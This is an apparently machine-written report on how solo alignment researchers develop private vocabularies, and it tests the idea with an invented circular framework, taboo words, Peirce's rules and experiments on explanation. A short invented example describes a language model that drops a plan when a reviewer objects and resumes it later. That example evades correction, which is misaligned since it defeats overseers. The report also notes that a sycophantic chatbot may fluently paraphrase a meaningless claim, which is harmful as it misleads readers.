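# Private Jargon and Idiosyncratic Frameworks in Solo Alignment Research

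## What a private vocabulary is and how working alone produces one

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values. Many alignment researchers work for AI companies, non-profit institutes or universities. Others work alone, on small grants or in their spare time, and some of these have developed a vocabulary and a system of concepts that outsiders cannot follow. Critics suspect that the unfamiliar words hide a lack of content, while defenders reply that a new subject needs new words. Readers with little time must choose which of these writings to study, and researchers who ignore all of them may miss a good idea.

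In this report, a solo researcher is someone who does alignment research without a supervisor, a team or a regular critical reader. A self-employed researcher with a weekly critic is not solo in this sense. A private vocabulary is a set of terms that one researcher has coined or redefined and that almost nobody else uses. An idiosyncratic framework, or framework for short, is a whole system of claims stated in such terms, so that no claim makes sense until the reader has learned the rest. A text is illegible if a competent outsider cannot check it in the time they would normally give it. Translation means restating a framework's claims, whether by the author or someone else, in standard terms, which are words and notation whose meaning an existing literature has fixed, such as those of probability theory.

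### Who works alone, and what they go without

Solo researchers are hard to count. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. It counts people by organisation, inferring headcounts from team pages, LinkedIn and published output, so it misses most people who don't belong to one. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, is an exception because the table lists him as a one-person organisation.

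Some researchers choose to work alone. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, recommended it in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* to technically trained people who want to set their own agenda. He argued that the field lacks even the right frames for its problems and therefore needs people who are not committed to the existing ones. Other researchers have less choice. The existing organisations are "small and selective", according to *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field*, and independent work depends on a patchwork of grants. Applications to MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* compares the programme's admission rate to Harvard's. *the leaky ai safety pipeline* recommends finding a mentor but acknowledges that there are not enough to go around.

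A doctoral student gets criticism without having to ask for it. Marius Hobbhahn, who did independent research alongside his doctorate, pointed out in *Some advice on independent research* that a supervisor may urge a student to drop a failing project, whereas someone working independently must decide alone. The Long-Term Future Fund wrote in *May 2021* (2021), a report on its grants, that students often do well to begin by imitating the research direction of the people around them, because that is where they can get the most detailed feedback. A student who does this presumably picks up the group's vocabulary along with its research problems.

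A laboratory employee has colleagues on the same project, and the company usually reviews work before publication. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned optics. Such review is a limited check, but it still requires someone other than the author to understand the text well enough to worry about it. Formal peer review does not clearly separate laboratory researchers from solo ones, because much of the field publishes preprints or posts on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers gather. Solo researchers mainly lack an informal reader, such as a colleague at the next desk who asks what a word means.

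Hobbhahn sketched how an independent project tends to go by default. A researcher has an idea, gets a grant, hits obstacles, narrows the scope twice and writes up the unfinished result as the money runs out. Readers offer some praise for the effort, and nobody has to question the researcher's terms at any point.

Researchers working alone can get feedback by seeking it out. Wentworth noted that experienced researchers ignore most posts they do not find promising, but are much more likely to respond to a direct request. *research without permission* describes how its writer, who came to the subject from product work and relationship coaching, posted ideas in AI communities and had them challenged by strangers in thoughtful, specific ways, which she valued because they had no reason to protect her. An independent researcher had less success after posting a draft method for giving an AI goals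 about the real world instead of about its sensor readings. This researcher admitted that the argument was informal and full of gaps, worried about having missed something obvious, and wanted to know what the biggest conceptual problems were and whether specialists already knew the method. A good supervisor could often answer the second question in a minute, but the forum's feedback team could not find anyone knowledgeable enough to look. This is one person's account, and silence can also mean that readers looked and saw nothing worth a reply.

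Solo work may also meet such silence because it is poorly promoted. Daniel Eth, in a grant report that a commenter quotes on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Independent research*, listed three hazards of long-term solo work: it can drift away from the field's concerns, it lacks feedback loops, and it gets less attention than other work of equal quality because no organisation circulates it. He thought the researcher he was funding had received less attention than her work deserved. He attributed this to weak promotion and few connections, and did not criticise her prose. Blaming vocabulary for the neglect of solo work requires ruling out this simpler explanation first.

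### Three kinds of private term

Readers gain more from learning some unfamiliar terms than others. Real private vocabularies take pages to explain, so two of the examples here are coined terms that have since spread beyond their first users.

Some terms are new names for new concepts. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses "sharp left turn" for the point at which an AI system's abilities begin to generalise very widely while its alignment does not generalise as well, so that safety properties which held before are likely to break. No established phrase means quite this, so a short name is useful. But he describes it with an image, in which the system "slides into" a "well" of capabilities, and a reader who wants to test the claim has to work out what measurable thing the well stands for.

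Other terms are new names for known concepts. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), TsviBT, a researcher who has spent about a decade on the hardest parts of alignment, tells newcomers to alternate "babble" and "prune", meaning to produce many ideas and then cut most of them. Computer scientists have long called this "generate and test". The new names don't make the advice worse, but they make it harder for readers who know only one set of terms to connect it to work that uses the other. Whole groups can do the same thing. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks compute what they compute) tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

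The third kind of term has no settled meaning, or none that a reader can recover. In one exchange on LessWrong, a reader objected to a poster's use of the phrase "alignment context" and said the poster had not explained it when asked directly. Another reader had also struggled with the same poster's writing, then gave it to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found that its paraphrase made the text understandable. Conversation with the poster appeared to confirm the paraphrase. So a term that looks empty can have a meaning the author never wrote down, and to an outside reader it looks the same as a term that has none.

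Shared words can also hide differences in meaning. An essay from the AI Objectives Institute, *the problem with the word alignment*, describes how some researchers use "alignment" for making a system do its tasks reliably and others for preventing AI from taking over, and how using the same word for both hides each group's theory of how the two are linked. But people argue in public about what "alignment" means, which doesn't happen with a word that only one person uses.

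An author working alone often cannot tell which kind of term they have coined, because whether a concept is new depends on what other people have written. The researcher who found no reviewer for a draft was asking whether a concept was new.

### From a note to a framework

A private vocabulary can form without any wish to be obscure. Suppose a researcher sees a language model drop a plan when a reviewer objects, then resume the same plan twenty steps later. She writes "rebound" beside the log as a note to herself, and the word is enough to remind her of what happened. A week later she writes that rebound gets worse in long tasks. She is now using the word as a label, and has begun to apply it to a second behaviour, in which the model finds a different plan for the same end. The following month she defines a "rebound-free" system and conjectures that every rebound-free system is safe to correct.

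If "rebound" means resuming the same plan, the conjecture is false, because a system could give up the plan and pursue the same end by another route. The conjecture is nearly true by definition if the word means pursuing the same end in any way. She has little reason to notice the ambiguity, because she knew what she meant each time she used the word.

In a research group, somebody would probably have asked in the first week whether she meant the plan or the end, and she could have answered in a sentence. After a year, answering the same question would mean reopening the dozen later notes that depend on the word. Some of her terms may by then have circular definitions, and a chatbot that adopts and elaborates on them does not replace a colleague who asks what they mean.

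It is harder to say how common this is among solo researchers. A LessWrong commenter who had thought about the problem for years wrote that any independent researcher whose work is illegible very likely has their own terminology to some degree. Another commenter in the discussion added that searching for earlier versions of an idea typically fails because two people with essentially the same idea usually describe it in completely different words. These impressions come from people who read a great deal of such material, but they are not based on a count.

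Writers sometimes know that a text is illegible and leave it that way. TsviBT says he compressed some of the core challenges of alignment into a single essay, and warns newcomers that it "probably won't be very useful" to them as written. He uses the word "illegible" for problems as well as writing. He thinks the most important problems in alignment tend to be hard to make clear to others, and that people who work on them get less funding, less mentorship and fewer collaborators. If he is right, rewriting can't remove all of the obscurity, because some of it comes from the subject.

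### Why the vocabularies stay separate

Soares has given a reason to doubt that these private languages will merge as the field grows. He observed that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that quadrupling the number of highly skilled people does not get the job done in about a quarter of the time. Each new researcher with the drive to lead pushes in a new direction. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy as people whose programmes hardly speed one another up. He guessed that good support might double the pace of one such person, but his own attempts to get several leaders to work in the same direction had failed. He attributed this to an enormous space of possible approaches, in which few people have an intuition they can follow and each such intuition is likely to lead somewhere different.

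Soares was talking about directions of research, so applying his point to vocabulary is an inference, though Wentworth makes a similar one. Wentworth quotes the historian of science Thomas Kuhn on optics before Newton, when each writer felt "forced to build his field anew from its foundations". He concludes that an alignment researcher must spend a great deal of effort explaining frames and tools to people who do not share them, and should learn some of the existing jargon to do so, though "definitely not all of it". A researcher who works alone may have no one who insists on these explanations.

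Soares thought the scattering was healthy on the whole, since fields often begin that way, but he worried about time. If every approach needed thirty years, adding more approaches would not bring the solution any sooner. One commenter replied that running more projects could shorten the wait. If the time each of *n* independent projects takes to succeed is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 years, the expected wait for the first success is 30/*n* years. Ten projects would cut it to three years, the same as if their efforts had added up perfectly. This assumption is optimistic, because an exponential distribution allows success on the first day. Another commenter pointed out that if every project needs some minimum time, the wait cannot be shorter than that. Someone else blamed the scattering on the forum's culture as well as the nature of the subject, arguing that academic publishing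 forces people to build on earlier work, while on LessWrong reinventing a method is more fun and earns more approval.

The arithmetic in favour of many separate searches holds only if other people can recognise the search that succeeded. If ten researchers work in ten private languages, one of them may find the answer in three years, and nobody will be able to tell which one has it.

The field also may not develop a common language on its own. In 2024 Wentworth wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* that his hope of the field settling on a shared paradigm was "basically dead", because most researchers had gathered around problems that are easy to work on. A later reviewer objected that the field, including its theoretical approaches, was growing every year, and saw most of the complaint as a difference in taste. On either view, theorists outside the main cluster still have to explain their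 ideas from scratch.

### Four claims

The case against private vocabularies consists of four claims that need separate tests, because a framework could be readable without being correct, or the reverse.

1. Private terms hide gaps. A gap is a definition, premise or proof step that the argument needs and the text does not supply.
2. They block criticism. Readers cannot find the crux, the single claim on which agreement or disagreement turns, and so they stay silent or attack the wrong point.
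3. They strand ideas. A stranded idea is a sound or useful one that others do not take up because they cannot read it.
4. They give way under translation. Once somebody restates the framework in standard terms, a competent outsider can see what it contains and what it lacks.

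## The arguments: hidden gaps, the cost of reading and the case for new words

A framework can have a gap at its centre even though the author has explained every term, because the explanations can be circular. Each uses another private term, which the author explains some pages away, and a reader may give up before discovering that the explanations lead back to the first term.

### A circle of three terms

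The framework in this example is invented. A researcher wants to show that an AI system will stay safe while its developers go on training it, and she writes three definitions:

- A system is *coherent* if it has a stable anchor.
- An anchor is *stable* if the system's drift is bounded.
- Drift is *bounded* if the system remains coherent.

She then argues, in what looks like a short proof, that a coherent system has a stable anchor, that its drift is therefore bounded, and that developers can therefore rely on it to stay safe.

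A reader can check this by replacing each term with the researcher's definition. "A system is coherent if it has a stable anchor" becomes "a system is coherent if its drift is bounded", which becomes "a system is coherent if it remains coherent". The final version gives no information about any system.

Her definitions establish only that the expressions "coherent", "stable anchors" and "bounded drift" apply to the same systems. They don't determine which systems those are. We could toss a coin for each of ten AI systems, say that the ones whose coins land heads are coherent and have stable anchors and bounded drift, and deny all three of the rest. Her definitions would hold, even if we read their "if" as "exactly when". The coins can fall in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and the definitions exclude none of them.

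Terms defined through one another can still have meaning. The equations *x* + *y* = 3 and *x* − *y* = 1 each describe one unknown through the other, and together they force *x* = 2 and *y* = 1, whereas *x* = *y*, *y* = *z* and *z* = *x* allow any number. Geometers also characterise points and lines through each other, with axioms such as "exactly one line passes through any two different points", which rules out many arrangements. The terms in Forrest Landry's argument that advanced AI cannot stay safe are also interdependent, which is not a fault in itself. A critic has to check whether the definitions rule anything out.

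The researcher can break her circle by measuring drift. She writes 1,000 test situations, records what the system chooses in each one at the start, and repeats the test every month. Drift in month *t* is then

*D*(*t*) = (number of situations where the choice in month *t* differs from the first choice) / 1,000.

She also has to set a limit on *D*. Because *D* can never exceed 1, every system would otherwise have bounded drift. Suppose she picks 5% over a year. A system is then "coherent" if, at each of twelve monthly checks, its choices differ from its first ones in no more than 50 of the 1,000 situations. If 80 choices differ in month four, the system is not coherent, and anyone with access to it can confirm this.

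The new definition also makes it clear that she never gave a reason why drift should stay under 5%. Her proof assumed this from the start, by assuming that the system was coherent. Suppose that each month's training changes 1% of the choices that had not yet changed, and never changes one back. Drift after *t* months is then 1 − 0.99*ᵗ*, which is 4.9% after five months and 5.9% after six. To keep drift under 5%, something would have to slow the changes or reverse them, and her framework describes no such mechanism.

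The step from low drift to safety also has a gap. A system that resisted correction in 200 of the 1,000 situations at the start would still resist it in all 200 if drift were zero.

She may object that by "drift" she meant a change in the system's goals, not in its choices. That would be a fair reply, and it would mean the translation was wrong. But it would also be the first informative thing she has said about drift, and it would raise the useful question of what an observer would see if the goals changed but the choices did not. Using mathematical notation would not have avoided this question, because writing *D*(*t*) ≤ ε without explaining how to compute *D* leaves the same gap.

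### Doing without the word

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Taboo Your Words*, described a general procedure for finding such gaps. The name comes from a party game in which a player must get a partner to say a word such as "baseball" without using that word or obvious related words such as "bat" and "pitch". In his version, people stuck in an argument stop using the troublesome word and its short synonyms. They may not invent a replacement and must instead describe "outward observables and interior mechanisms".

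His follow-up essay, *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, recommends picturing the thing as if for the first time, so that a bat becomes a long, tapering wooden rod that a person can grip and swing. LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* compares the technique to what philosophers call "unpacking", which means expanding a doubtful term into its component concepts instead of swapping it for a synonym.

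Avoiding a word can resolve a disagreement or reveal one. In Yudkowsky's essay, Albert believes that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry believes that it does not. When they stop using the word "sound", it becomes clear that Albert meant acoustic vibrations and Barry meant an auditory experience, so they have nothing left to argue about. Two people may also agree that Socrates is human and, because they share the word, not notice that only one of them expects hemlock to kill him. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say yes if asked whether artificial intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He thought they might find that they disagreed if they had to describe, without words like "computers" or "think", what they expected to see.

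The ban on synonyms exposes the invented framework. The researcher's own definitions make "stable anchor" and "bounded drift" synonyms of "coherent", so she can't use any of the three and has to describe what the system does. Asking her for a definition would have worked less well, because she could have answered with another private term. Yudkowsky made a similar point about free will. He said people who try to define it can talk at great length, so he would ask them to describe what they think people have or lack without using the phrase.

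He admitted that his method takes more effort than the usual one. It also produces long sentences. If the definition of each private term contains two more private terms, and the definitions go five layers deep, one word expands into 2⁵ = 32 expressions. Nobody could write a whole paper like that, so the procedure is better suited to checking the one or two claims an argument depends on. The expansion can stop as soon as both sides expect to observe the same things.

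### Suggestive names

Much of the invented argument's appeal comes from the ordinary meanings of its words. "Coherent", "stable" and "anchor" all suggest reliability, so a reader is partly persuaded that the system will behave predictably before reading any reason to think so. With arbitrary labels, the argument becomes "a G1 system has a G2, anything with a G2 has G3, and so G1 systems are safe". Most readers would then ask what G3 is and what it has to do with safety.

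The computer scientist Drew McDermott recommended this exercise to AI programmers in the 1970s. He complained that researchers called the main loop of a program "understand" before they had shown that it understood anything, and he thought the programmer was the person most likely to be misled by the name. He suggested that they call the loop G0034 and see whether they could convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding, or else name it after what it visibly did, such as finding intersections in a network of nodes.

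Suggestive names cause trouble when they describe what the author hopes to have built. They do no harm in ordinary programming, because anyone can check that a routine called "sort" has put a list in order.

Established terms have the same weakness. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its behaviour, "reward" is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the system. Readers can easily assume from the word that the system wants the number, which is a separate claim and may be false. So a good translation has to describe the procedure or equation behind a term, not just replace a private word with a familiar one. If drift were called "share of changed choices", for example, few readers would mistake it for a guarantee of safety.

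### A word with one user

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. Nobody else can know what the sensation is, and the man cannot define "S" in words. He can only concentrate on the sensation as he writes the sign. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* quotes Wittgenstein's objection that the man has "no criterion of correctness". Whatever seems right to him will be right, so it makes no sense to talk about "right".

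The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* argues that the diarist has nothing to remember correctly or incorrectly, because concentrating on a feeling while making a mark does not establish a use for the mark. If "S" simply means whatever he feels now, then "this is S" can never be false. On this account, many commentators misread the diarist's problem as one of bad memory.

The argument does not strictly apply to alignment frameworks. Wittgenstein was discussing words that only the speaker could possibly understand, not personal codes, which other people could in principle decipher. "Anchor" is supposed to refer to something about an AI system, which other people can examine, and whoever coined the word could teach it to them. A solo researcher is in the same position as a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth and invents a language for his own use. According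 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument doesn't rule out even Crusoe's language, because he lives in a world that does not depend on his impressions of it.

Even so, if an author could teach a word but never has, her use of it has no actual check. Suppose the researcher calls a system "coherent" whenever it seems so to her, and adjusts what she means when a case surprises her. She will be right every time, for much the same reason as the diarist.

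Wittgenstein's discussion contains a remedy. He imagined the diarist discovering that whenever he writes "S", a manometer shows that his blood pressure has risen. The diarist can now use "S" wrongly, and the sign has a public meaning, something like "my blood pressure is rising". It no longer matters whether the private feeling was the same each time. Measuring drift over 1,000 situations likewise gives "coherent" a public meaning and makes it possible to use the word wrongly.

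The researcher could also run a simpler check that needs no instrument. She shows a colleague ten logs and tells him which ones come from coherent systems, then they each sort fifty new logs separately. If each calls about half of the logs coherent, they would agree on about 25 by chance. Agreement on 45 would show that the word has a meaning she can teach, though her claims about coherent systems could still be false. If they agree on only 26, she has not taught him a usable meaning and may not have one herself.

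### Rules for coining terms

The philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce coined many terms and drew up rules for doing so. One rule, in the *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce* (1994), permits a new term even for a conception that differs "by a hair's breadth" from one that already has a suitable name. But the author must first consider carefully whether the term fits the conception and whether it will interfere with existing or later terms. The term should also have a "distinctly technical appearance", which would exclude "anchor".

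Peirce wanted authors to feel almost as bound by the terms they coin as by other people's, and more bound than anyone else once others have accepted those terms. A solo researcher can easily break this rule without noticing, as the earlier example of "rebound" showed.

He accepted that new vocabulary is sometimes needed. Another of his rules was to introduce new systems of expression when important new connections between conceptions come to light. In a 1902 manuscript transcribed by volunteers on FromThePage, he wrote that a new term is not superfluous when the existing one positively hinders philosophy. He added that the rules must give way to an "unmistakable and urgent need", but that this was no excuse for evading their spirit. He also wanted ambiguous terms reformed, citing the scholastics' *conscientia*, which meant both consciousness and conscience.

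Peirce did not always follow his own rules. The meanings of many of his terms changed over half a century of writing, and he sometimes introduced new terms without explaining how they related to the old ones, although he never meant to publish most of his manuscripts. A contributor to a discussion list on his work complained in *Re: Peirce List* (2019) that people invoke the ethics of terminology mainly against other people's innovations. An author can avoid that charge by applying the rules to her own terms. Before coining a word, she can write down the nearest existing term and one case in which using the new word would lead to a different answer. If she can't find such a case, she can use the existing term.

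### When a text is worth reading

An outsider has to decide whether to start reading before knowing if the terms are circular. Let *p* be the chance that a text holds a valuable idea, *V* the number of working hours that the idea would save, and *c* the number of hours it takes to judge the text. On average, reading is worth it if

*p* × *V* > *c*.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that one unfamiliar text in 200 contains a valuable idea, which would save its reader 400 hours, or ten working weeks. The expected gain from a text is then 400/200 = 2 hours. A half-hour summary is therefore worth reading, but a framework that takes 60 hours to learn would need at least a 60/400 = 15% chance of containing such an idea, which is thirty times the assumed chance.

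A summary could persuade a reader to go on, but it would have to be very good. At one in 200, the odds that the framework is valuable are 1 to 199, while the required 15% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 5.7. The summary would raise the probability that far only if a valuable framework were about 35 times as likely as a worthless one to produce it. A solution to a problem that the reader knows to be hard might be strong enough evidence, but a page of unexplained terms would not. If the author also offers a six-hour version, those hours are worth spending once *p* reaches 1.5%, and a valuable framework then has to be only about three times as likely to produce the summary.

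Two texts of equal length and merit can deserve very different treatment from a busy reader if only one of them can be sampled. The reader of a 60-hour textbook can open it in the middle, check one claim, and stop if the claim is wrong. Suppose an hour of this exposes nine out of ten worthless texts. A worthless text then takes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 6.9 hours on average, and starting to read is worthwhile once *p* passes about 2%. A reader cannot sample a framework in this way, so its threshold stays at 15%.

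The calculation so far includes only one reader's hours. If 50 researchers would each save 400 hours, *V* rises to 20,000. With a one-in-200 chance that the framework is valuable, the expected gain is then 100 hours, more than the 60 hours one person would need to read it. So each researcher may be right to skip the framework even though the field would gain by paying somebody to read it, provided that the others trust the reader's verdict and the reader can restate anything good in a form they can use quickly. The work would still be slow, because someone reading for 1,800 hours a year would get through 30 such frameworks and find a valuable one about every six or seven years.

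High stakes don't help a reader choose among frameworks that all aim to prevent human extinction. An author may object to counting hours because *V* is enormous for an idea that could prevent extinction, so *p* × *V* exceeds *c* however small *p* is. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to every unreadable text about preventing extinction. A reader with 600 hours a year and 200 such frameworks that take 60 hours each can read only ten of them that year. Multiplying *V* by a million for all 200 leaves their ranking unchanged.

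Because her hours are limited, she should rank texts by *p* × *V*/*c*. When *V* is the same for all texts, the ranking depends only on *p*/*c*, and a six-hour text scores ten times higher than an equally promising 60-hour one. Higher stakes make each of her hours more valuable, which is a reason to start with the texts she can judge quickly. An author's claim that *V* is larger for their framework gives her little help, because every other author can claim the same and she would have to learn the frameworks to compare them. Independent evidence about *p* is more useful, such as a prediction that came true or a recommendation from someone who has read the whole text and whose judgement she trusts.

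The appeal to high stakes does hold against a reader who never opens anything unfamiliar. If the stakes are that high, she should set aside some hours for unfamiliar texts, though the argument gives no basis for choosing which ones.

### The case for new words

Defenders of private vocabularies can accept this arithmetic and still think that critics ask for standard terms too soon. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus using infinitely small quantities, and mathematicians did not make it rigorous until the nineteenth century. Anyone who refused to read it without proper definitions would have missed one of the most useful ideas in science. Fields often advance using slightly faulty concepts until researchers have learned enough from them to find better ones. Alignment researchers have a further difficulty, because some of their terms refer to systems far more capable than any that exist,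 so they cannot define those terms by measurement.

This is a good reason to tolerate an undefined term, but the author should still give examples. People who used early calculus could work out tangents, areas and orbits, and others could check the answers. An author who uses "coherent" can likewise describe one system that is coherent and one that is not, imaginary if necessary, and explain what differences an observer would see. The defence also does not cover proofs, because someone who cannot yet say what drift is has not proved that it is bounded.

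A second defence is that old words bring wrong assumptions with them. Suppose a researcher believes that trained AI systems have nothing like a lasting goal, only habits that particular contexts trigger. If she writes "goal", readers will imagine a target that the system pursues across situations, which is what she denies. A translator who replaces her term with "goal" may produce a clear claim that she does not hold, and then refute it. In her case a new word avoids this misreading, and Peirce's 1902 rule would allow it.

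But she can explain in ordinary English why she needs the word. The phrase "habits that particular contexts set off" shows readers which assumption she rejects. If someone translates her claim badly, she can describe a situation in which the two versions lead to different predictions. An author who can do neither has given readers no reason to think the old word was misleading.

Defenders also argue that deep work may need years of seclusion, citing Einstein's work on general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. In their view, somebody has to rework the basic concepts of a subject, and adding people does not help much because each step depends on the one before. A researcher who had to justify every half-formed idea to outsiders might abandon the good ones along with the bad.

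Those two careers were less solitary than the argument implies. Einstein asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, to help him find the geometry he needed. Over his lifetime, Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters and received more than 16,200, although many had nothing to do with physics. Grothendieck had close collaborators and ran a regular seminar.

Seclusion can still excuse silence while the work is going on, but it is a weaker excuse once the author publishes and asks outsiders to accept the result. Seclusion also leaves funders with a difficult choice, because three years of deep thought can look the same from outside as three years of elaborating an empty vocabulary. Einstein had published special relativity before he began work on general relativity, so his colleagues had reason to put *p* well above one in 200. A researcher with no such record is asking for the same patience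 on much less evidence.

The remaining defence is that writing for outsiders takes time away from research. A group whose members share the same premises can work faster in shorthand, and may reasonably accept some confusion among outsiders. Reading the existing literature before writing also has drawbacks. One LessWrong commenter said they often ran out of energy for a topic before writing anything down, and worried that reading other people's views first could overwrite the subtleties of their original thought.

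That is a good reason to write the first draft in one's own words and look for the standard terms afterwards. The argument for shorthand applies much better to a team than to a solo researcher, who has no colleagues to share the shorthand with. She can use it freely in her private notes, but once she publishes them, nearly every reader will be unfamiliar with it.

### Who should pay for clarity

Alignment researchers disagree about how to divide this work between writers and readers. Some think writers should do all of it. They argue that a biologist can send a confused newcomer to a textbook, but alignment has no agreed basics, so writers must define, illustrate and repeat everything. Others reply that such writing takes a lot of effort, often more than it is worth, and that it is reasonable to write only for people who already accept the main premises. A third group points out that long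 explanations can fail because a reader who suspects that a subject is silly won't finish a long text about it.

Suppose, again for illustration, that an author could spend 100 hours on a translation that cuts the time needed to judge her framework from 60 hours to six. Each person who would otherwise have learned the framework without the translation saves 54 hours, so two such readers together save more time than she spent. Anyone else would have to spend 60 hours learning the vocabulary before starting to translate. On these figures, the author should do most of the translating if she expects even a few serious readers.

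If she expects none, she has to consider whether the obscurity is the reason. She could begin with a summary, much shorter than a full translation, that takes half an hour to read and states the central claim in ordinary words. Writing it would take her perhaps a few days, and by the earlier arithmetic an outsider has reason to read it even at one chance in 200. Experiments on explanation offer evidence about how well authors can do this without help.

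Her readers can help too. One suggestion on LessWrong was that when a commenter asks what a term means, the author should edit the post to define it where it appears. This takes the reader a minute and the author a sentence, and it helps everyone who reads the post later. If the new definition contains another private term, the reader can ask about that one too. With the invented framework, the third answer would use the word "coherent" again.

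## Experiments on people who write for themselves and those who read them

An author summarizing her work for outsiders has to guess which of her words they will understand, and they have to guess whether the unfamiliar ones mean anything. Psychologists have tested both guesses with volunteers who described odd shapes, tapped out songs or explained how zippers work. They did not recruit alignment researchers, so we can only infer how the results apply to alignment frameworks.

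### How a description turns into shorthand

In one common type of experiment, two people go through the same set of figures several times. One partner describes each figure so that the other can pick it out. The figures have no ordinary names, so the pair has to find its own. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) followed one pair who needed 54 words and six turns of conversation for a single figure on the first trial, 11 words and two turns by the third, and four words by the sixth. A phrase such as "the person climbing the stairs" shrank to "stair climber". Other teams found the same pattern, including Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer in experiments published in 1964 and 1966.

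Someone who joined on the sixth trial might not know which figure "stair climber" meant, even though both partners could use the phrase without error. Obscurity alone is therefore weak evidence that a term is meaningless, and a critic who suspects that something is missing still has to identify what it is.

The partner contributes a lot to this process. Galati and Brennan (2010) describe how a speaker who lacks a ready name for something often begins with a long, provisional description, full of hedges such as "sort of". The hedges disappear and the two settle on a short term only after the listener accepts or changes the description. *Grounding in communication* (1991) gives the example of Alan calling his feet "my dogs". For this to work, he and Barbara must both come to believe that he means his feet, and she has to show him that she is following.

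A solo researcher's terms probably get shorter too, since she uses them every day, but nobody else has accepted or changed the long version first. She may drop a hedge because she has grown used to the term, whereas a partner would have asked her to keep it.

Michael Schober and Herbert Clark asked in 1989 whether an overhearer who listens carefully can understand a speaker as well as the speaker's partner does. They were arguing against what they called the autonomous view of conversation. *Listeners as Co Narrators* describes this as the view that a speaker delivers polished monologues for a passive listener to comprehend. If that were right, an overhearer who catches every word should understand as well as the partner. Schober and Clark expected the partner to do better, because only the partner can stop the speaker and ask for a different description. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark report that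 the experiment confirmed this.

Readers of a published framework are in a similar position to the overhearers, and often a worse one, because they first meet the terms in their final, shortened form. The result supports the claim that private vocabularies block criticism, since a reader who misunderstands what a term refers to will criticise the wrong thing. Unlike the overhearers, forum readers can ask questions, but this helps only if the author answers.

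Roche, Zgonnikov and Morett suggest that listeners who can't ask for clarification may also give up on confusing speakers and turn to people who are easier to follow, even if those people know less. They had in mind the COVID-19 pandemic, when some of the public preferred politicians to medical experts. If alignment researchers behave the same way, they will pass over sound ideas written in private terms for weaker ideas that are easier to understand. This is a conjecture, and the overhearer experiment did not test it.

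### Tappers who expected to be understood

An author could prevent many of these failures if she knew when readers were lost. Elizabeth Newton tested how well people can judge this in her Stanford doctoral dissertation, *The rocky road from actions to intentions* (1990). In the game she studied, one player, the tapper, chooses a well-known song such as "Happy Birthday to You" and taps its rhythm on a table, and the other player has to name the song.

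According to Gizmodo, about fifty students took part, and the tappers expected their partners to recognise about half of the songs. The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners* gives a total of 120 songs tapped, from a list of 25, and a success rate of 2.5%. So the listeners named three songs, while the tappers had expected about sixty. Picking titles at random from the list would have got nearly five right on average. The dissertation is unpublished, and these figures have become famous through retellings like these two.

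The usual explanation is that a tapper hears the melody in her head as she knocks and finds it hard to imagine the knocking without it. A researcher who writes "anchor" may likewise have in mind the dozen cases that led her to the word. Her feeling that a paragraph is clear is then poor evidence that readers will understand it. If they say nothing, she may conclude that they understood and had no objections.

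The experiment helps explain how private terms can block criticism and keep ideas from reaching others without the author noticing. It doesn't test whether such terms also hide gaps in the author's thinking, because every tapper was tapping a real song. The size of the error may not carry over to writing either, because tapping removes the pitch of the notes and, unlike authors, the tappers could not add any explanation.

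A solo researcher can easily test how well she judges the clarity of her own writing. Before she posts a summary, she could predict how many of ten readers will be able to restate its main claim, and then ask them to try. If she predicts eight and only two succeed, she learns that she overestimated its clarity, which she could not have learned by rereading the draft. The readers should be people, because a sycophantic chatbot may produce a fluent paraphrase of a claim that has no clear meaning.

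### Explaining how a zipper works

Newton's tappers knew their songs, but an author can also be mistaken about how well she understands her own subject. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people easily make this mistake about everyday objects, and called it the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, including zippers and can openers. For four of these items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

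Participants gave lower ratings after trying to explain. They also overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists have since reported the illusion in children too. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied 48 children in each of three school grades.

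One possible cause is that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it and isn't interested in radio waves. An answer about the buttons can feel like an answer about the mechanism. The researcher behind the invented framework could make this mistake with "anchor". She knows that an anchor is supposed to keep drift bounded, but may not notice that she doesn't know how it would do so.

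Three preregistered experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) suggest that a researcher may not find her gaps by explaining each term and noticing where her confidence drops. In the first, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for all six, including the five they had not explained.

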